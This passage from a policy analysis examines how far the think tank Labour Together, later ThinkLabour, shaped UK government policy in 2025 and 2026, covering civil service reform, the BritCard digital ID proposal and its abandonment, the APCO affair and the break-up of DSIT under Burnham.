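The timing does not support the case for Labour Together's influence either. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, had talked publicly about removing poor performers the weekend before the Guardian's story. The government published its planning bill in the same week as the speech, and must have been drafting it for some time. Labour Together could have suggested either measure privately months earlier, but there is no evidence that it did. The boldest item on its list was merging or abolishing departments. That would have been the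 strongest sign of influence if Starmer had taken it up, but no evidence has emerged that he did.

The decision to abolish NHS England is harder to explain because it was so sudden. About six weeks before the speech, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, had said he had no plans to abolish it. The history Timmins gives in *Keir Starmer's decision to abolish NHS England is a high-risk strategy* does not depend on Labour Together's influence. Successive health secretaries had resented the body's power over policy, a 2022 law had let ministers direct it, and the department had hired more officials to watch it, so two sets of people were doing overlapping work. That explains why ministers wanted a change, but not why Streeting changed his mind so quickly. Someone at Labour Together may have helped persuade him or Starmer, but nobody involved has said so.

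### The papers that did appear

No final report under the name Project Chainsaw is known to exist. Labour Together did begin a series on state reform later in 2025, and the first paper, *Getting Britain off the ground*, covered planning. Written with the think tank Centre for British Progress, it examined whether planes could take off from a third runway at Heathrow before the next election. The usual planning consent can take six years or more. The paper proposed a special act of Parliament, passed in about seven months, that would grant every consent at once and nearly eliminate the risk of defeat in court. It also proposed a shorter runway, to avoid moving the M25 motorway. It suggested that ministers could then use the same method for power lines, reservoirs and railways. There is no sign that they adopted it.

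In September 2025 *A progressive case for state reform*, by Hyman and Labour Together's chief policy adviser, Morgan Wild, rejected the chainsaw outright. They argued that the populist right had not thought through the consequences of its cuts, which could put lives at risk. But they shared its impatience with Whitehall, and in the full paper they called for smaller departments to set strategy and temporary teams to carry out missions. Each team's leader would have a budget, a direct line to a senior minister and freedom to hire at market rates.

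Their example of how to work was the government's smartphone app, which officials had launched in a basic form and planned to improve through testing. The app shows that this method can work for a digital product, but it is less clear that it would work for knife crime, where the team would depend on police forces, schools and courts it did not control.

Georgia Gould, by then an education minister, wrote the paper's foreword. She had championed Test, Learn and Grow, a Cabinet Office programme of small local experiments in public services, so she was sympathetic to the paper and had experience of reform. But her foreword mostly described what the government was already doing, and she had just left the job in which she could have acted on the rest of the paper.

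### What had changed by 2026

The abolition of NHS England went ahead slowly. In November 2025, *Transforming our health service* (Streeting, 2025) gave March 2027 as the target date, subject to Parliament's approval. Streeting expected the wider reorganisation to cut about 18,000 posts and save more than £1 billion a year by the end of the Parliament.

The results were smaller in the civil service. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) credited ministers with slowing the growth in staff numbers and setting targets for savings instead of arbitrary job cuts. It also welcomed experiments with AI, including a tool for government communications staff. But the civil service was still growing and was 35% larger than at its low point in 2016. By August 2025, departments had applied for only 30 people to leave under the new scheme for mutually agreed exits. The digital centre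 of government understood its problems, but the institute doubted that the centre had enough power over other departments to solve them.

The institute judged the idea of missions too broad to guide any of this, because ministers had applied the label to cost-cutting, moving jobs out of London and abolishing NHS England. In *Keir Starmer failed to make government work better*, White partly blamed Starmer's choice of Chris Wormald as cabinet secretary, and thought reform became urgent only when Antonia Romeo replaced him.

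Darren Jones, who became chief secretary to the prime minister in September 2025, made the most sustained attempt. He announced a programme in January 2026 and reviewed his work that July in *Remaking the state*, a speech given when he expected to lose his post. By his account:

- Top officials now had performance indicators that reflected ministers' priorities. Some departments had set none the year before.
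- Bonuses had become larger and rarer, and pay progression throughout the senior civil service would depend on performance.
- Specialists in AI and data were working in 19 departments. One had built tools at Wandsworth prison that saved officers hours of work, and other prisons were adopting some of them.
- A National School of Government and Public Services would open in the autumn to train officials and ministers.

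Jones had good reason to present his record well, but these changes are specific and go further than the general promises of 2024. Nothing connects them with Labour Together. Jones gave the speech to Re:State, a different think tank, and said that he agreed with much of its work. The published version does not mention Labour Together, but officials had removed the party-political passages, so the omission is only weak evidence against a connection.

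Jones had not managed to change the structure of Whitehall. He still wanted a proper department for the prime minister and the cabinet, and a rethink of the economic departments. He had also asked whether the government had cut staff in London as it handed powers to the mayors, and learned that staff numbers there had gone up.

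## Digital ID and the loss of influence, June 2025 to December 2026

Labour Together's best claim to have influenced Starmer is on digital ID. In June 2025 it proposed a compulsory digital ID to make illegal working harder. Starmer announced one that September, and the policy lasted ten months.

*BritCard* (Innes, Wild and Boxall, 2025) proposed a free smartphone credential for everyone with the right to live or work in the UK. Labour MPs Jake Richards and Adam Jogee wrote the foreword, which presented the card as part of the party's answer to illegal migration.

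Employers and landlords already had to check that a new worker or tenant had the right to be in the country. Migrants could usually prove it online with an eVisa, but British and Irish citizens showed a passport or one of 15 other documents, and it was fairly easy to borrow or fake one. Enforcement was also rare. Innes and colleagues calculated that a typical employer could expect an official check once every 150 years, and a landlord could expect a fine once every 7,650 years.

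### How BritCard would work

Under their design, a check on a new worker would go as follows:

1. The worker sets up an account with GOV.UK One Login, the government's single sign-in service, and proves who they are, in most cases with a passport.
2. A new Home Office service looks them up in the passport or visa records and issues a credential. This goes into GOV.UK Wallet, an app for official documents that the government was already building.
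3. The worker unlocks the wallet and presents the credential, which the employer reads with a free app.
4. The app verifies the credential's digital signature, displays a photograph for the employer to compare with the person, and shows whether the right to work is permanent or tied to a visa.
5. The Home Office receives a record that the check took place.

Landlords would do the same with new tenants. In the last and most original step of the design, the Home Office could compare the number of checks a company had made with the number of employees on its tax records, and send inspectors to the companies with the biggest gaps. This would not catch employers who pay workers in cash off the books, and Innes and colleagues accepted that those employers would need other kinds of enforcement.

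Labour Together put the cost of building the system at £140 million to £400 million, with another £5 million to £10 million a year to run it. The components it priced come to £70 million, and it thought the total should stay within £150 million even after a 50% allowance for optimism. But the expensive part was likely to be checking the identity of people without documents. In the 2021 census, 8 million UK residents had no passport, and officials would have to establish who many of them were, sometimes face to face. Even £400 million looks low compared with the scheme that gave EU citizens settled status after Brexit, which took on 6 million people at a predicted cost of about £500 million and could rely on identity documents that applicants already held.

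The evidence of public support came from Labour Together's poll of 1,912 adults in late February 2025. About 80% supported a card that employers would use to check the right to work, and 79% supported one for landlords. Support was high among voters for every main party. But the question, as printed, covered uses of the card and did not mention compulsion. When asked about risks, 40% chose misuse by government "down the line" and 33% chose the cost.

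### The scheme Starmer announced

Starmer announced his digital ID scheme on 26 September 2025. The details here come from the UK government's *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK* and its explainer from the same day, *Digital ID scheme* (2025).

| Feature | BritCard | Starmer's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Enforcing migration rules, with easier public services to follow | Combating illegal working, with easier public services as a second aim |
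| Who would get it | Everyone with the right to live or work in the UK, free | All UK citizens and legal residents, free |
| Compulsory for | New jobs and new tenancies | Right-to-work checks only |
| Timetable | Available from September 2027, compulsory from March 2028 | Compulsory by the end of the Parliament |
| Where people would keep it | GOV.UK Wallet, reached through One Login | On their phones, alongside a digital driving licence |
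| Data for enforcement | A record of every check, which the Home Office would compare with tax data | "Intelligence data" on businesses making checks, to help the Home Office act against illegal hiring |
| People without smartphones | A printed version or smartcard, and help in person | Physical alternatives, subject to consultation, and help in person |
| Cost | £140–400 million | No estimate |

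The government's plan matches this proposal much more closely than its policies matched any of Labour Together's earlier ones. The data on employers' checks is the best evidence of influence, because a government could introduce a digital ID without collecting it. It is not conclusive, since officials designing an app to read credentials might easily think of logging each use themselves. Ministers also dropped the proposed name and the requirement for tenants.

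The broader idea was much older. According to the Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards*, Blair's government gave illegal working as one of its reasons for identity cards, which it made law in 2006 and the coalition scrapped in 2010. Blair took up the subject again in 2023 through TBI, sometimes with the former Conservative leader William Hague, arguing mainly that digital ID would make public services cheaper and more personal. In April 2025 a group of Labour backbenchers began a campaign that combined this argument with the case for enforcement against illegal working. Labour Together had polled on the two arguments together about five weeks earlier, so it may have had the idea of combining them before the MPs did, or worked on it with them.

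Labour Together also borrowed directly from TBI. In an earlier newsletter, *Why all the fuss about digital ID?*, Innes used TBI's estimates that a full system would cost about £1 billion to set up and save taxpayers a net £2 billion a year. She argued mostly for convenience and better use of data, and mentioned illegal migration only in passing. By June she and her co-authors were arguing that the government should start with one or two politically important uses and build towards the system TBI wanted. The most likely account is that TBI kept digital ID on the agenda and Labour Together worked out a compulsory version, aimed at migration, that Downing Street could announce.

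No minister or official appears to have publicly credited BritCard with influencing the policy, and the way the government made the policy leaves few documents to check. Dunlop and Rutter write in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising* that No 10 had the policy developed in secret because it badly wanted a measure against irregular migration. McSweeney was No 10 chief of staff at the time, but nothing published shows what part he played.

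### Innes and Simons in government

Guido Fawkes reported in September 2025 that Liz Kendall, the new science secretary, had hired Innes that month as a special adviser. No official or established news source seems to have confirmed it. If the report is right, Innes arrived at most a few weeks before the announcement, so she could have helped with the details and presentation but probably not with the decision. She could have made her case to ministers in private before she was hired.

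Simons joined the government 19 days before Starmer's announcement. The UK government's *Josh Simons MP* dates his Cabinet Office post from 7 September 2025 and a second post, at DSIT, from 9 January 2026. His responsibilities included introducing digital ID, according to Markson's *Cabinet Office minister resigns* (2026). He had to defend a system that ministers had designed in private, although his book had argued that institutions should open the design of such systems to public debate.

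### The retreat from compulsion

Just under three million people signed a petition against the scheme. Opponents feared mass surveillance, leaks of personal data and high costs. The government replied that the police would have no power to demand the ID, and that people would keep it on their own devices and share only the facts each check required. Innes and colleagues had proposed similar protections. In their design, each department would keep its own records, and the system would use "zero-knowledge proofs", a form of encryption that lets someone prove a fact, such as having the right to work, without revealing the data behind it.

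These measures address the worry about leaks well, but they address surveillance less well, because the Home Office would still have received a record of each check and, over time, a list of everyone entitled to work or rent. Innes and colleagues also suggested using the card later to control access to welfare benefits. People therefore had some reason for the most common fear in Labour Together's own poll, which was that a future government would ask for more.

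Dunlop and Rutter made the more practical objection that ministers never explained why employers in the shadow economy, who ignored paper documents, would be more careful with digital ones. The record of checks partly answered this, since it would expose companies that declared their workers but skipped the checks, though not companies that left their workers undeclared.

The government began to change its argument, stressing less paperwork and easier access to services in *New Digital ID to make life easier for millions*. It then dropped the plan to make everyone hold the ID to prove their right to work, as Pinsent Masons reported. Responsibility moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, where Darren Jones took charge of rescuing the policy. By March 2026, ministers were consulting on a voluntary version, with responses due by 5 May, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government opens consultation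 on digital ID scheme* (2026). They also planned a Digital Access to Services Bill and a people's panel of citizens to discuss the scheme over the summer. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee published a report on the plans, *Mandatory to manageable*, on 20 May.

Employers' checks would still become digital, but workers would be able to use something other than the government's ID. The scheme now looked more like TBI's proposal than Labour Together's, because it had lost the compulsory part that set BritCard apart.

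Dunlop and Rutter thought the policy had been "pretty much dead on arrival". Labour had not put it in the manifesto, the Treasury had not funded it in the spending review, and Starmer did not mention it in his party conference speech a few days after announcing it. Labour Together deserves only part of the blame. Innes and colleagues had advised ministers to agree a strategy across departments, publish a white paper, allocate money, build prototypes and involve the people most likely to have trouble with the system. Downing Street may have taken the policy from their paper, but it ignored most of their advice on preparing it.

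### The APCO affair and a new name

By the time the consultation opened, Simons had left the government. While he was running Labour Together, The Sunday Times had reported on its undeclared donations, and he had hired APCO Worldwide, a public affairs firm, to investigate. According to Markson, APCO agreed to examine "the sourcing, funding and origins" of the newspaper's reporting. APCO's work included personal information about one of the reporters, Gabriel Pogrund, and referred to two other journalists, Harry Yorke and Henry Dyer, as "persons of interest".

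In *Letter from Josh Simons MP to Prime Minister*, Simons (2026) said he had wanted to find out whether hackers had obtained confidential material and had also reported the matter to the National Cyber Security Centre. He feared that opponents would use the material before the election, and he was especially worried about a forthcoming book by Paul Holden, which he thought played down antisemitism in the party under Corbyn. He said he had never sought to smear reporters, had removed the material about Pogrund, and had learned only a few weeks earlier of the label applied to the other two.

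Magnus (2026), in *Letter from the Independent Adviser to the Prime Minister*, found no basis for saying that Simons had breached the Ministerial Code. Simons took this as clearing him, but the finding was narrower. The code covers what ministers do in office, so Magnus mainly considered whether Simons had been honest in his recent public statements, and accepted that he had made them in good faith. Simons had admitted to Magnus that the terms agreed with APCO were wider than he had understood, and that he had confirmed its appointment too hastily and without legal advice. Magnus warned Starmer about the distraction and possible damage to the government's reputation. Simons resigned the next day, 28 February 2026, less than three weeks after McSweeney.

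By then, Alison Phillips, a former editor of the Daily Mirror, had succeeded Ashworth as Labour Together's chief executive (LabourList, *Alison Phillips appointed as new chief executive of Labour Together*, 2025). In *Message from CEO Alison Phillips following recent media reports* (2026), she wrote that she was "horrified" that investigators had looked into reporters' backgrounds and sources, and promised to help with any appropriate inquiry.

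In May the think tank became ThinkLabour. Phillips explained the change in LabourList's *ThinkLabour will be an open, collaborative organisation with no interest in factions* (2026), which referred to the controversy "earlier this year" and to changes that would prevent a repeat. That wording links the new name to the APCO affair rather than to the fine for undeclared donations almost five years earlier. The article does not describe the changes or promise to stop donating to MPs or lending staff to politicians.

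ThinkLabour gave Burnham's leadership campaign staff and IT equipment for 19 days, worth more than £22,000, according to openDemocracy's *Labour’s biggest donors backed Burnham for PM, disclosures reveal*. Two of the think tank's donors also supported the campaign. David Sainsbury, who gives ThinkLabour £125,000 a quarter, provided almost £140,000 in contractors and office costs on the day Starmer said he would stand down, and Gary Lubner gave £25,000.

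### Burnham's Downing Street

In May, Simons gave up his seat in Makerfield so that Burnham could return to Parliament, saying the country needed "urgent, radical, courageous reform" (LabourList, 2026). Burnham won the by-election and became prime minister on 20 July. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Bolsters No 10 With New Hires* (2026) reported that people had expected Simons to run policy in Downing Street, but that he was taking a "breather" instead.

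Phillips did get a post, as Burnham's deputy chief of staff. She had been transition director for his campaign, with the task of turning No 10 into an effective team. ThinkLabour still had a former leader close to the prime minister, but her career had been in journalism and communications, and there is no sign that she took the job to promote its technology policies.

Burnham cancelled the digital ID scheme in his first days in office. He had been responsible for Blair's identity cards as a junior Home Office minister, and had warned soon after Starmer's announcement that the new plan could take up a great deal of time and come to nothing. New Statesman (2026) reported the government as saying that scrapping the scheme would pay for removing VAT from domestic energy bills from 1 October, a saving of around £45 a year. Dunlop and Rutter pointed out that the scheme had never had a budget,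 so there were no savings to spend. They seem to be right. About 60 people were working on the project and technical work had not begun, so stopping it would free up very little money compared with the cost of a national tax cut.

One Login, the wallet, and digital right-to-work checks using private providers were expected to survive. These were the parts of BritCard that the government had been building before Labour Together wrote about them.

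### AI policy after DSIT

Burnham also abolished DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, its work went to three places:

- **Science and innovation** joined the business department.
- **The Government Digital Service** went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which also took over policy on digital identity.
- **AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute** moved to the Cabinet Office.

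A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, similar to the department Jones had wanted, houses the AI Taskforce that Ilott has led since August. Burnham dismissed Kendall, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). A special adviser's appointment normally ends with the minister's, so Innes probably lost her post too.

The government's aims for AI changed less than its departments did. It wants the taskforce to use AI for growth, prosperity and better public services, the same aims as Clifford's plan. Kanishka Narayan, who had worked on AI as a junior minister under Starmer, became the first AI minister to sit in the cabinet, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). Starmer had also wanted No 10 to drive AI policy.

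Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* called the break-up a mistake. DSIT had been through a difficult reorganisation to take on digital government and was beginning to work well. Narayan's responsibilities are now split between the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office, while the Government Digital Service, including the incubator where officials build AI tools, is in a third organisation. The digital service struggled to change other departments when it was last in the Cabinet Office, so being close to the prime minister may not be enough. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) noted a further division between the AI Security Institute and the officials responsible for cybersecurity.

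Dunlop's criticism is persuasive on delivery, because the people who set AI strategy no longer work in the same department as those who build the tools. The reorganisation also broke up the digital centre of government that Middleton had helped design.
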